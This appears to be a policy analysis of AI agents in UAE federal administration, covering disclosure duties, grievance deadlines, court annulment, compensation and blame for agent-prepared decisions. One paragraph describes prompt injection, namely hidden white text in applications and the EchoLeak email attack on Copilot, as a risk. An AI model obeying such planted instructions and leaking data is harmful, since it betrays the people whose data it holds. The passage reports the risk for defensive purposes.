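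Shared technology adds to the risk because one faulty update to a common system reaches every ministry. Inception42, a unit of the Abu Dhabi technology group G42, plans to install agents across the federal government, according to circuit.news' *Abu Dhabi’s Inception42 installs AI agents across UAE government*. Federal entities will also share the FedAI system. However, engineers can monitor and repair a common system more cheaply than 50 separate ones, and one repair reaches every ministry.

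Attackers may prefer to keep an agent running and misuse it. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as white text on a white page in a licence application. In 2025 Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker use a single email to make the assistant leak internal data, without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that developers may never fully eliminate such attacks. The decree-law's data limits would reduce the damage, because a hijacked agent can leak only the data it can access.

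The clearest official description of a fallback to staff is in the National Committee's August guide, which describes a handover to a specialised employee. This would help a single applicant whose request is stuck, but it is much less clear what would happen if an agent failed for every applicant at once. Dubai Media Office credits the government's technical support agent with "ensuring business continuity", but that agent can't restore a system it depends on.

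The industry ministry's combined package saves employees about 14,600 working hours a year, according to ministry figures reported by Technical Review Middle East. That is the work of about eight full-time employees. As a fallback if Mira failed after its launch, the ministry would need roughly that many people who still knew the procedures, and a way to collect the data that customers used to enter in 275 fields. Customers would also wait longer, since the redesign cut processing from five days to five minutes. The ministry could keep staff in practice by having them process a day's applications by hand every few months.

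A large service could not keep enough spare staff to replace its agents fully during an outage, so it would have to decide in advance which cases to handle first, such as a permit for a medicine shipment, and which can wait. It would also need a rule for deadlines. The decree-law forbids uses of AI that undermine the time limits and rights in existing legislation, so a company that could not file its tax return during an outage might have grounds to contest the late penalty. The tax authority could avoid such disputes by extending the deadline by the length of the outage.

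## Notice, grievance and appeal for the person affected

Monitoring will miss some wrong decisions, and the people affected may be the only ones who notice, because they know facts that the agent and its auditors don't. They may want to know whether an AI system was involved, learn the reasons for the decision, have the authority reconsider it, or have a court annul it. The law treats these separately, so a person can get one without the others. For example, a letter can disclose that an agent prepared a refusal without giving any reason for it.

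Suppose Amina, who runs a plant nursery in Fujairah, applies to a federal ministry for a permit to import seedlings. An AI agent collects her records from several government systems, finds that inspectors seized an infested shipment last year, and recommends refusal. An official agrees and signs. But the shipment belonged to another importer with a similar name. Amina and the permit rules are invented, but the general deadlines and courts in her case come from UAE law.

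### Being told that an agent was involved

According to the official summary in Emarat Al Youm, the AI decree-law requires that a person be told when AI systems played a substantial role in preparing a decision or procedure that has a legal effect on that particular person. Disclosure is subject to the requirements of secrecy, security and the protection of information.

The summary does not define a substantial role. An agent that only forwarded Amina's application to the right office probably didn't have one. The agent in her case chose the evidence and proposed the outcome, so it almost certainly did. An agent that only summarises a file is harder to classify, but if the official reads nothing else, what they know about the case depends on the agent's summary. The ministry will decide for itself whether an agent's role was substantial, and an applicant who receives no notice has little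 reason to question that decision.

The duty covers refusals, fines and cancellations, because each changes the legal position of a particular person. It does not seem to cover a general fee increase that an agent helped to draft, or a practical harm such as a longer wait. It also does not apply to tools outside the decree-law's scope, such as a program that only analyses data and makes suggestions.

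The exception for secrecy and security makes sense in some cases. If the tax authority told a suspected fraudster which records its agent had compared, the suspect could alter the others. But telling people only that an agent took part would rarely reveal anything useful, so the authority could usually disclose this and withhold the details. The summary does not limit the exception in this way or specify who checks whether an entity has used it properly.

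It also sets no deadline or form for the notice. A general statement on a ministry's website that it uses AI would be a weak way to comply, since the duty is to inform the person concerned. The missing deadline matters because Amina has a limited time to sue. If she learns about the agent after that time, she can't use the information to challenge the refusal.

She may learn very little even from a prompt notice. "An AI system assisted in this decision" would satisfy the wording of the summary without mentioning the seized shipment. A more useful notice would list the records the agent relied on, name the office responsible and explain how to file a grievance (a complaint asking the authority that made the decision to reconsider it). The Cabinet could require this in its general controls.

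### Keeping the rights that already exist

Under the decree-law, the use of AI may not impair the safeguards, procedures, time limits or rights in existing legislation. These include the rights to file a grievance, object, appeal and request a review, but only where the law already provides for them, according to the summary in Al Bayan. TAG 91.1 has the same condition in English, with the words "provided by law".

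The decree-law therefore preserves existing remedies but creates none, so the remedies a person has depend on the statute behind each decision. The UAE Ministry of Justice's *Cassation No. 18 of 2021*, a judgment in a federal employee's case, shows how many stages a statute can provide. After a violations committee demoted the employee, she took a grievance to a grievances committee, which did not accept it. She then lodged an objection, and finally asked a court to annul the demotion. She would have kept all these stages if an agent had prepared her disciplinary file. But the decree-law doesn't give Amina any such committees if the rules on plant imports don't provide for them.

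Preserving existing rights still gives the affected person some protection. A ministry cannot argue that a refusal is exempt from appeal because software produced it, and it cannot replace a formal grievance with a chatbot conversation. It also cannot shorten a deadline for objections on the ground that its agents now work faster.

However, the summary doesn't require a person to decide the grievance, and the decree-law's flexible rule on human review may not either. An agent that reread the same register would probably refuse Amina again. She would be much better protected if every grievance had to be decided by an official who took no part in the original decision.

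Officials had said little about appeals before December. The April announcement did not cover them. The National Committee's August guide allows users to object, but it is unclear whether their objections have any legal force. On 1 October, Al Bayan columnist Nidal Al Tunaiji was still asking who would review an algorithm's decision and who would be responsible if it was wrong. The decree-law refers people who want a review to the remedies they already had.

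### Grievance and annulment under federal law

The main deadlines come from the Civil Procedure Law (UAE Ministry of Justice, *Federal Decree Law No. 42*, 2022). Article 3 gives a person 60 days to ask a court to annul an administrative decision. The period runs from the day the authority publishes the decision or notifies the person, or from the day the person is proved to have had "certain knowledge" of it. The limit dates from November 2014, according to *Challenging administrative decisions of government in the courts*, an article by the UAE law firm Hadef & Partners.

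Filing a grievance under the procedure in the relevant legislation interrupts the 60-day period for suing. The authority then has 60 days to decide, and must give reasons if it rejects the grievance. If it does not answer in time, its silence counts as a rejection. The period for suing starts from the rejection, whether express or implied.

Filing a grievance before going to court is compulsory in some cases and optional in others. *Administrative & Public Law* (Anis, 2025), a guide to UAE law, warns that a court may decline to hear a case if the claimant skipped a compulsory grievance. Some subjects, such as tax, have their own committees and deadlines, so a person needs to check the statute behind the decision before relying on the general rule.

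Article 24 gives the Abu Dhabi Federal Court of First Instance exclusive jurisdiction over disputes involving ministries and federal entities. According to Anis, the losing side can appeal to the Federal Court of Appeal and then, on points of law, to the Federal Supreme Court. The UAE has no separate administrative courts, though ordinary courts may have specialised panels.

Courts generally review only final decisions. Anis gives the example of a procurement committee whose choice of supplier still needs senior management's endorsement. That choice is preliminary, so a losing bidder normally has to wait for management's decision before going to court. An AI agent's recommendation or risk score would probably also be preliminary. Courts also do not review acts of sovereignty, such as decisions on national defence, the armed forces and foreign affairs. A permit to import seedlings is very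 different from these, but it is less clear whether the exclusion applies when an authority refuses an ordinary application on security grounds.

The Federal Supreme Court has recognised several grounds for challenging a decision. Each of them could apply to a decision that an agent prepared:

| Ground | A possible case involving an agent |
|---|---|
| Breach or misapplication of the law | The agent applied last year's import conditions |
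| Procedural error | The ministry skipped a hearing that the statute requires |
| Lack of competence | The agent issued a decision that only an official may take |
| Defective reason | The seized shipment belonged to someone else |
| Abuse of discretion | The official used the power for an improper purpose |

Failing to disclose an agent's role might count as a procedural error. However, the summary specifies no consequence for this, and a court could find that the failure did not affect the outcome.

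A claimant can also challenge a general rule indirectly. Anis explains that only people directly affected by a decision may sue, so they may struggle to challenge a regulation before an authority applies it to them. Once it does, they can dispute the regulation as part of their case against that decision. Amina could therefore challenge a ministry regulation that her agent-prepared refusal relied on, but a growers' association that had not submitted an application itself might not be able to.

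An amendment to the Civil Procedure Law took effect on 1 January 2026. Clyde & Co's *The submission of the grounds of appeal* (2026) describes a change to when someone appealing a judgment must file the grounds. The 60-day periods here come from the 2022 text, so a claimant should check them against the amended law.

### Amina's refusal, step by step

Suppose the ministry notifies Amina on 1 March 2027, the decree-law is in force by then, and the permit rules allow a grievance but set no special deadline. The day of notification does not count towards the 60 days.

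| Date | Step | How Amina could lose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The ministry notifies her of the refusal | She overlooks the notice, or it gives no reason |
| 29 March | She files a grievance | She uses the wrong channel, so the time to sue keeps running |
| 30 April | Last day to sue if she has filed no valid grievance | She believes that her complaint has stopped the clock |
| 28 May | The ministry's 60 days to answer end | It never replies, and she still doesn't know the reason |
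| 27 July | Last day to sue if the ministry hasn't replied | She is still waiting for a reply |
| January to July 2028 | A court gives judgment in a straightforward case | She has missed at least one planting season |

The first problem is notice. If Amina learns of the refusal through a government app, the app's records may prove when she opened the message and so when she had certain knowledge of the decision. The position is less clear if she never opens it. Under the Civil Procedure Law, court papers sent by email or text message count as served on the day they are sent. That rule doesn't cover a ministry's own decisions, but the ministry might argue for a similar approach. A second message to people who have not opened a refusal would cost the ministry almost nothing.

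The authority may then tell her only that she does not meet the requirements. Article 3 requires it to give reasons when it rejects a grievance but not when it makes the original decision, although the law on a particular permit may require them earlier. Arabic legal writing distinguishes a decision's *sabab*, the facts and law that justify it, from its *tasbib*, the written statement of reasons. The decision to refuse Amina has a defective *sabab* because the shipment wasn't hers, and a court could annul it on that ground. But without a *tasbib*, she may not know about the shipment she needs to dispute.

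Amina could ask for more information. Anis describes a 2017 government guide under which people submit a request online and the authority responds within 15 working days, well before Amina's deadline to sue. But the authority may withhold information for reasons that include personal privacy, and because the record of the shipment concerns another importer, it could withhold the entry that would prove the mistake. The ministry could avoid this by giving her the date of the seizure and the permit number, which should be enough for her to show that the shipment was not hers.

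A lawsuit that seeks only the reasons for a decision may fail. The National's *Supreme Court rejects lawsuit over blocked online forum* reports that a man sued to make the telecommunications regulator disclose why it had acted against the forum. Every court up to the Federal Supreme Court rejected his case, partly because he was not the right person to bring it. Amina would be in a stronger position because the ministry refused her own application and she would be asking the court to annul the refusal.

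A grievance is probably her best option. An official who compares the permit number on the seizure record with hers could correct the mistake in a few minutes. If the ministry rejects the grievance, it must give reasons, and she may first learn of the shipment from them. If it doesn't reply, the law lets her sue, but she gets no explanation. Agents could help by drafting a reasoned reply to every grievance, as long as an official checks that the reasons are true.

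Amina must also use the right channel. Under article 3, only a grievance filed according to the relevant legislation interrupts the time limit for suing. If she presses an "object" button in an assistant and receives an acknowledgement, she may reasonably think she has filed one. If a court disagreed, her time would run out on 30 April, even though the ministry might still be discussing her objection with her. The government could prevent this by treating every objection made through an official assistant as a formal grievance.

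If Amina sues, she must do so in Abu Dhabi, though the law lets her file electronically where the court offers it. The courts normally use Arabic. She can speak through an interpreter, but she needs certified translations of documents in other languages. According to Anis, a straightforward case takes about six to 12 months, and courts tend to ask public bodies for relevant documents. The agent's decision record could then show where the false match came from. The Civil Procedure Law also allows an early application when someone fears that evidence of a right may disappear, which might help if the ministry planned to delete the record.

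Winning would not necessarily get her the permit. Annulment restores the situation before the decision, so her application would be pending again. The court can order the ministry to act if the law requires it to grant the permit, but if the ministry has discretion, it could refuse again for a valid reason. Temporarily suspending the refusal would not help her much, because she would still have no permit, but suspension would be far more useful to someone fighting the cancellation of a permit they already hold. She would have to claim compensation for the lost season separately.

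The remedies work worst when no final decision exists. If the agent kept asking Amina for one more document, she might wait for months without a refusal to challenge. Under Article 3, an unanswered grievance counts as rejected, but the article has no such rule for an unanswered application. A deadline in the permit rules, after which an official had to take over the file, would solve this.

### If an emirate makes the decision

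Suppose Amina also wants to build a greenhouse in Dubai, and Dubai Municipality refuses the building permit after its own AI agent has prepared the file. Because the municipality is an emirate body, the AI decree-law would not require it to tell her about the agent. Any such duty would have to come from Dubai's own rules.

She could still challenge the refusal, because her general remedies do not depend on whether an authority used AI. Her case would go to the Dubai courts rather than the federal courts. Afridi & Angell's *Litigation and Enforcement in the UAE* (2019) lists Abu Dhabi, Dubai and Ras Al Khaimah as the emirates with courts outside the federal system.

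The deadline is less certain. The Civil Procedure Law applies to civil proceedings before "the courts of the State", and article 3 doesn't mention federal decisions specifically. But Anis describes the 60 days as the limit for contesting federal-level decisions. The law also lets emirates with their own judiciary set up courts or committees for particular disputes. Amina would be wise to act within 60 days and check whether Dubai requires a different procedure or an earlier step.

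When the two levels of government share data, one mistake could involve both. If the municipality relied on a false entry in a federal register, it could reconsider Amina's building permit, but only the federal body in charge of the register could correct the entry. She might have to pursue the permit and the correction at the same time, through different procedures and possibly in different courts.

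### Why the personal data law doesn't help

A UAE law appears to cover Amina's problem. Article 18 of the *Federal Decree by Law Concerning the Protection of Personal Data* (UAE Legislation, 2021) gives people the right to object to decisions that result from automated processing, particularly those that have a legal impact or harm them. If they ask, the organisation must include a person in the review of the decision. Article 13 also lets people request information about such decisions.

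But article 2 excludes government data and government entities that control or process personal data, so Amina can't use these rights against the ministry. The article also excludes personal data held by security and judicial authorities. The law probably doesn't cover a private contractor that runs the ministry's agent either, when the contractor handles government data for the ministry.

If a private company's software rejected Amina for a job, she would have a stronger right on paper than she has against the ministry, because she could demand that a person review the decision. The law's definition of automated processing includes systems with limited human supervision. In practice, these rights may be hard to enforce. According to DLA Piper's *Data Protection in UAE*, the government had not published the law's executive regulations by 6 January 2025, more than three years after issuing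 the law. Companies have six months to comply after the regulations are published.

The government could give people a right to human review of refusals and fines prepared by AI agents without letting anyone escape a tax bill. It is reasonable to argue that government should be treated differently from companies, which usually need a person's consent or another legal basis to use their data. A tax authority has to assess people who would rather not be assessed, and a taxpayer should not be able to stop an assessment by objecting to the software. This is a reason to deny people a right to stop the processing, but not a right to human review.

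### Two European rules

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, covers public authorities as well as companies. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are a contract, explicit consent, and a law that authorises the decision and protects the person's rights. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

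The word "solely" leaves the same gap as Germany's section 35a, which an authority can avoid by having an official approve the decision with a click. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023 in a case about Schufa, a German credit agency. It ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. By similar reasoning, Amina might argue that the refusal she received was automated even though an official signed it. She would need evidence that the official relied heavily on the agent, which could be hard to get.

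The UAE's disclosure duty avoids this problem because it applies whenever AI played a substantial role, even if an official signed the decision. But it only entitles Amina to know about that role, while article 22 restricts the decision itself.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is closer to what Amina needs. It gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The high-risk uses include decisions on public benefits and residence applications, so the article could help someone whose residence permit was refused. It probably wouldn't help Amina even in Europe, because the high-risk uses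 don't include permits to import seedlings.

Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments that would postpone the Act's main rules on these high-risk systems to December 2027 at the latest. The amendments would not change the date of article 86, but the article depends on the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, which would be postponed. It may therefore have little practical effect until those rules apply.

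Some European governments go further in their own guidance. *Guía para la adopción ética de la inteligencia artificial* (2026), a guide for public bodies from Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation, states that AI does not replace human decisions and that the final administrative decision always rests with people. In the UAE, refusals under fixed rules can apparently be automatic, so an applicant may not reach a human decision-maker until the grievance stage, or possibly until the case goes to court.

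## Who answers when an agent's decision does harm

Annulling a wrong decision does not make up for the harm it has already done. In a hypothetical case, a tax auditing agent examines a furniture importer in Sharjah and finds AED 2 million in its bank account that does not appear in its declared sales. The money is a loan from the owner, but the agent treats it as income and prepares an assessment of AED 180,000, at the corporate tax rate of 9 per cent. A tax officer approves it in eight seconds. The company pays to avoid a penalty, misses a payment to its main supplier and loses a contract that would have earned it AED 60,000. Months later, the authority accepts that the money was a loan.

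The importer may want someone to explain why the authority treated a loan as sales, someone to pay for the loss, or someone to admit wrongdoing. These are different kinds of responsibility, and different people may bear them. A director general who took office last week may have to explain the mistake without deserving any blame. An authority may have to pay even if all its employees followed their instructions. An engineer who ignored a failed test may deserve most of the blame but never pay the importer anything.

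### What the AI decree-law settles

According to Al Bayan's summary, the AI decree-law keeps the competent authorities responsible when they use AI. Using an agent is not delegation, so the tax authority can't send the importer to the software company for an answer. The importer can see from the letterhead which authority to ask and, if necessary, sue.

The Arabic word in the summary, *mas'uliyya*, can mean responsibility in general or legal liability to pay, and the summary does not specify which. It also does not mention compensation, the position of individual officials, or whether an authority that pays can recover the money from an official or a supplier. The Cabinet's general controls will cover "supervisory responsibility" for AI systems, so they may identify a person within each entity who has to answer for its agents. The importer has to rely on the ordinary law for the other points.

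### Compensation from a public body

The main rules are in the civil code, the *Federal Decree by Law of 2025 Promulgating the Civil Transactions Law* (2025). It came into force on 1 June 2026 and replaced a 1985 law, according to White & Case's *Rewriting the foundations*. Its articles on harmful acts apply to any "natural or legal person", subject to special legislation. They don't mention ministries or AI, but the Federal Tax Authority is a legal person, and UAE courts applied the old code to public bodies, including in cases about errors in public hospitals.

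Under article 246, anyone whose act harms another person must compensate them. When the act is an official decision, courts usually look for an unlawful decision, a loss and a causal link between the two. The importer has a good case that the decision was unlawful, because the law does not tax a loan as income.

Article 266 makes a principal liable for harm that a subordinate causes while performing their duties or because of them. It applies if the principal has actual authority to supervise and direct the subordinate. This is stronger than the old code, which only allowed a judge to order the principal to pay. The officer who approved the assessment is clearly a subordinate of the tax authority, but the agent isn't, because it isn't a person. If an agent issued an assessment with no officer involved, the importer would have to argue that the authority itself committed the harmful act. The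 decree-law would support this argument because it keeps responsibility with the authority.

The importer could also invoke article 271, which makes people who control machinery, or things that need special care, liable for the harm these cause unless they could not have avoided it. The importer would not have to identify a careless employee, but a court may well decide that the article covers only physical objects.

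The importer has separate claims for the AED 180,000 and the AED 60,000. The company never owed the tax, and the code requires anyone who receives a payment that was not due to return it. That duty does not apply if the payer knew the money was not due, unless someone coerced the payment. The importer did know, but it can argue that the threat of a penalty left it no choice. Tax legislation has its own procedures for disputes and refunds, which the importer would normally have to use first.

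The AED 60,000 is lost profit. Article 255 allows compensation for it if the loss was a natural consequence of the harmful act. The authority might reply that a healthy company would have borrowed the money to pay its supplier. The court can also reduce the award under article 253 if the importer contributed to the harm, perhaps by labelling the loan badly in its accounts. The owner could also claim for moral harm if the assessment damaged their reputation or financial standing.

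A claim for compensation expires three years after the injured person learns of the harm and who is responsible for it, and in any case after 15 years. This is much longer than the usual 60 days for seeking annulment. It is less clear whether a court would compensate someone for a decision they never challenged, so the importer should not rely on the longer period.

### What the tax officer risks

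The importer could sue the officer personally. Under Article 247, when one person causes harm directly and another causes it indirectly, the direct actor is responsible. The officer signed the assessment, so a court might regard the officer as the direct actor and the team that configured the agent as an indirect cause.

Article 251 protects public officials who were carrying out a law or a superior's order that they had to obey, or believed they had to. They must also show that they had reasonable grounds to think the act lawful and that they took due care. An instruction to clear 2,000 files in an eight-hour day might count as a superior's order, though an agent's recommendation does not. That would leave about 14 seconds per file, and the officer could argue that nobody can take more care in that time. The authority could reply that an officer who had not read the file had no grounds for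 thinking the assessment lawful.

If the authority pays the importer, article 267 lets it recover the money from the officer, but only to the extent that the officer is liable. An officer with a defence under article 251 would owe nothing. An officer without one could have to repay up to AED 60,000, which could be several months' pay.

Federal employees can also be disciplined under the UAE government's *Federal Law by Decree No. (49) of 2022 on Human Resources*, which the government portal still lists as the governing law in *Employment laws for the government sector*. The law requires them to do their work accurately, carefully and without negligence. The penalties are a written notice, a written warning, a deduction of up to ten days' pay for each violation, one to three months' suspension without pay, and dismissal. A disciplinary penalty does not rule out a civil claim or a prosecution.

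Employees who break these duties on instructions escape a penalty only if they warned their manager in writing and the order to go ahead was also in writing. Responsibility then passes to whoever gave the order. This defence is narrower than the one in the civil code, so an officer who silently accepted the daily quota might owe the importer nothing and still lose ten days' pay. The officer would have a much stronger defence after writing "I can't check a tax file in 14 seconds" and receiving a written instruction to continue.

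The officer's employer decides on the penalty. According to *Frequently Asked Questions Concerning the Federal Decree-Law No. (49) of 2022* (2024), published by FAHR, the federal authority for government human resources, the government abolished the committees that handled violations and gave their role to each entity's human resources department. The change was meant to make the process simpler and faster. The officer can still file a grievance and an objection and then go to court, but the employer that set the quota makes the first finding about whether the officer or the quota was at fault.

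Different rules apply to ministers and directors general. Article 64 of the constitution makes each minister personally responsible to the president and the Supreme Council for the work of their ministry. This means a minister may have to explain a failure and perhaps resign, but not pay for the harm. Directors general are appointed by federal decree, and courts cannot hear a challenge to a federal decree that ends someone's service. The leadership can therefore quickly remove a director general over a failed agent, whether or not the director general was to blame.

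### Matthias and the responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines can do harm for which nobody is responsible. He reasoned that people can answer for what a machine does only if they control it, which requires knowing enough about how it will behave and being free to choose differently. The programmer of a conventional tax calculator wrote its rules, so someone can trace a wrong result to a rule and its author. But a learning machine's behaviour comes from its training and experience, and neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict it. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

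In the importer's case, no engineer wrote a rule that an owner's loan counts as sales. The model inferred this from a line on a bank statement, and the team that configured the agent did not foresee it. The officer did not know how the agent had reached the figure. By Matthias's test, none of them seems to have controlled the error.

However, the authority did choose to use the agent, decide which audits to give it and set the time for review. It knew, or should have known, that language models sometimes misread documents. It could have tested the agent on a thousand completed audits and counted how many loans the agent mistook for income. A driver who never tests the brakes cannot predict where the crash will happen, but still deserves blame for it. Daniel Tigard makes a broader objection in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that people hold each other responsible in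 several ways, and that when a machine makes one of them difficult, others are usually still available.

The objection is convincing if the authority skipped the tests. If the authority tested the agent thoroughly and found that it made fewer mistakes than officers, but the agent still got the importer's case wrong, perhaps nobody deserves blame. That would be acceptable as long as the importer received its money. A patient who has a rare side effect from a properly tested medicine is in a similar position. Matthias thought the gap affected legal liability as well as moral responsibility, but the law can make someone pay for harm they did not control, as article 266 does when it makes an employer pay for a subordinate's mistake.

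### Thompson and the problem of many hands

In the importer's case, too many people may be responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Because many officials contribute to a government decision in many ways, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for the result.

Thompson preferred to judge each official's responsibility individually. In his view, officials are responsible for an outcome if something they did, or failed to do, helped to cause it, and if they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Judging them is then largely a matter of examining their excuses. Ignorance, for example, is a poor excuse for someone who should have found out. He rejected two common solutions: blaming the person at the top of the hierarchy, which ignores what subordinates knew and did, and blaming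 the whole organisation, which treats an official who objected the same as one who pushed the decision through.

| Person or body | Part in the wrong assessment | Likely excuse | Weakness of the excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax officer | Approved it in eight seconds | The queue allowed no more time | The officer never objected |
| Configuration team | Did not test the agent on owners' loans | An officer would catch any errors | The team could have measured how long officers took |
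| Officer's manager | Set 2,000 files a day | The authority had a conversion target | The manager could have asked for a slower rollout |
| Director general | Put the agent into use | The risk assessment was favourable | The assessment counted on a review that barely took place |
| Supplier | Provided a model that misreads transfers | The customer had promised human review | The supplier could have disclosed how often the model makes such errors |

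Several of these excuses rely on someone else's check. The engineers were less careful because an officer would review the result, and the officer may have been less careful because engineers had tested the agent. An investigator who asks about each person in turn can see that both checks were weak.

In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that an organisation which can form judgements and act on them is fit to be held responsible itself. His reason for blaming the organisation is that serious harm can occur even when every individual has a good partial excuse. If only individuals can be responsible, their share of the blame may not match the harm, and organisations could arrange their work so that nobody is ever to blame.

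Both seem right, but about different kinds of responsibility. The importer should not have to wait for compensation while investigators compare the excuses of five parties, so the tax authority should pay. But if the matter ends there, the money comes from public funds and the manager can set the same quota again. Thompson's questions help decide who has to change something.

### Elish and the moral crumple zone

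The tax officer is the easiest person to blame because the record includes both the officer's name and the eight seconds. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technological system even though the operator had little control over it.

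One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the system had signaled the valve to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. They then reduced the emergency cooling. Many accounts blame the accident on operator error, although the control panel's designers had made that error likely.

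The tax officer saw a finished assessment and a button to approve it, with 2,000 files in the queue. A log that recorded only who approved the assessment would make the officer look careless. If it also recorded the length of the queue and which manager set it, an investigator could see how much control the officer had. The civil code's preference for holding the direct actor liable could also count against the officer, though article 251 gives a court some room to protect them.

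But the nearest human sometimes deserves the blame. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. US investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and they also criticised Uber's poor supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but did not charge Uber. As Elish's idea would predict, only the person nearest to the machine faced a criminal penalty, but her job was to watch the road and she could have done it.

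If the tax officer had only 20 files that day and approved them all in three minutes to leave early, the authority would be right to penalise the officer. Excusing everyone who works with an agent would remove a reason to take care. Punishment should depend on the officer's workload, the information on the screen and the freedom to refuse, and a disciplinary inquiry should have to establish all three first.

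### Rewards for adoption and penalties for mistakes

Dubai Media Office reported in April that ministers, directors general and entities are assessed on how quickly they adopt AI tools and how well they master them. Aletihad described in May a link between staff training and promotion. Neither the assessment criteria nor the promotion link includes any measure of errors, upheld complaints or decisions that a court has annulled.

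The programme's accuracy target is the closest thing to a measure of errors, but the government has not said that a minister's assessment depends on meeting it. Each entity's team could also include errors among the indicators it sets for its conversion.

As a result, a tax officer can lose ten days' pay for careless approvals, while the announced criteria reward senior officials for a pace that may have caused the carelessness. Those officials may still worry about errors, since a scandal could end a career. But most wrong decisions never become scandals, so the fear of one is a poor substitute for regular measurement. Al Hassan (2026), in *When AI lightens the workload, decisions get heavier*, writes that institutions must preserve human judgement and accountability to keep public trust. Changing what the government measures would be a practical way to do this.

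Liability to pay compensation gives an authority some reason to be careful, but only if people claim. Suppose two assessments in every thousand are wrong, a wrong one costs a company AED 30,000 on average, and a ten-minute review catches 60 per cent of the errors and costs AED 20 in staff time. Each review then prevents an average of AED 36 in harm (0.002 × 0.6 × 30,000), so it is worth doing. But if only one company in four claims compensation, the review saves the authority only AED 9, which is less than it costs. These figures are invented, but an authority has less reason to review decisions whenever the people who suffer a loss rarely recover it.

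The government could correct this by assessing directors general on how many of every thousand agent-prepared decisions turn out to be wrong. Upheld grievances alone would be a bad measure, because each authority decides its own grievances and could improve its score by rejecting them. Court rulings and independent rechecks of randomly chosen files would be harder to manipulate. The score should also adjust for the kind of work, or the head of an authority that issues only routine certificates would do better than the head of the tax authority.

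### Inception42, Microsoft and the other suppliers

Inception42, the G42 unit installing agents across the federal government, has the clearest role of any supplier in the agents themselves. The company says they will carry out complex, multi-step tasks with limited human intervention, according to circuit.news. The rollout is part of a wider collaboration between G42 and Microsoft, which the two companies expect to bring $15.2 billion of AI investment to the UAE. Inception42's chief executive, Ashish Koshy, said the rollout has a fixed timetable. A fixed timetable can give a supplier a reason to launch an agent before testing is finished, as an adoption target does for a ministry.

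On 27 November 2026, the government also announced partnerships with Etisalat, Inception42, Presight, ai71, Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle, Amazon Web Services and Accenture. *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (Ata, 2026) describes their role as training federal employees through courses, labs and workshops. A company that only taught the tax officer how to use an agent would bear little responsibility for the importer's assessment. It might bear more if its course had taught officers to trust the agent and left out its known weaknesses. Some of the nine may also supply technology under other agreements, as Inception42 does.

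Commercial contracts for cloud software commonly limit the supplier's liability, often to the fees the customer paid over the previous year. The government may have negotiated better terms, but none of the contracts is public, and the announcements do not mention liability, insurance or compensation.

Article 257 of the civil code limits such contracts by voiding any term that excludes or reduces liability for a harmful act. A contract between the tax authority and its supplier also cannot impose obligations on the importer, who never signed it, so the importer could sue the supplier directly. The importer would have to prove that the model caused the loss even though an officer approved the assessment, and the rule on direct actors would make this difficult.

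The tax authority has a better chance of recovering money from the supplier because the two have a contract. If that contract sets a fixed sum for a failure, article 340 of the civil code allows the authority to claim more when it can prove fraud or gross fault (UAE government, *مرسوم بقانون اتحادي لسنة 2025 بإصدار قانون المعاملات المدنية*, 2025, Arabic text). An occasional misreading of a bank statement would probably not be gross fault, but concealing test results that showed frequent misreadings might be.

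The government could also use article 229, which allows two parties to agree on a benefit for someone else. If the supplier agreed in the contract to compensate people harmed by a faulty agent, the importer would have the right to claim that compensation directly from the supplier. Suppliers would charge more for such a promise, but the government could use the price to help gauge how reliable they thought their agents were.

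Several of the companies have ties to the state. Inception42 is government-backed, Presight also belongs to G42, ai71 comes from an Abu Dhabi government research body, and a federal investment fund owns most of Etisalat. A ministry may hesitate to sue such a company, but it could still withhold payment or end a contract, and close ties may make it easier to get a fault fixed.

The government also screens AI companies before it gives them contracts. Omar Al Olama, the AI minister, told Frontier Enterprise that companies need a certificate called the AI Seal to be eligible for government contracts, and must show how their models work to get it. This should make errors easier to explain later. But the scheme, which Dubai introduced, ranks companies largely by their presence and investment in the UAE. If two companies make similar pitches, the government agency has to choose the higher-ranked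 one, even if its agent makes more mistakes.

### Chief AI officers

The chief AI officers, whom Al Olama considers essential for accountability, could help with the problem of many hands, because each entity has a named person to ask. When the importer's assessment is wrong, the tax authority's chief AI officer should be able to find out which version of the agent prepared it, who tested that version and how many other companies that version affected. That would satisfy the duty to explain, as long as the officer has to explain this to someone outside the project.

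The authority must still pay, even if it has a chief AI officer. Whether the officer deserves blame depends on their powers. Al Olama described the job of chief AI officers as implementing the AI strategy and did not mention a right to refuse a launch. The official summary of the decree-law does not mention these officers. An officer who can only carry out the strategy could become another crumple zone, with a senior title but no more control than the tax officer had. The Cabinet could make the role more useful by requiring chief AI officers to sign each system's risk assessment and by letting them block a launch, with a written record whenever the head of the entity overrules them.

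## Scrutiny from outside the government

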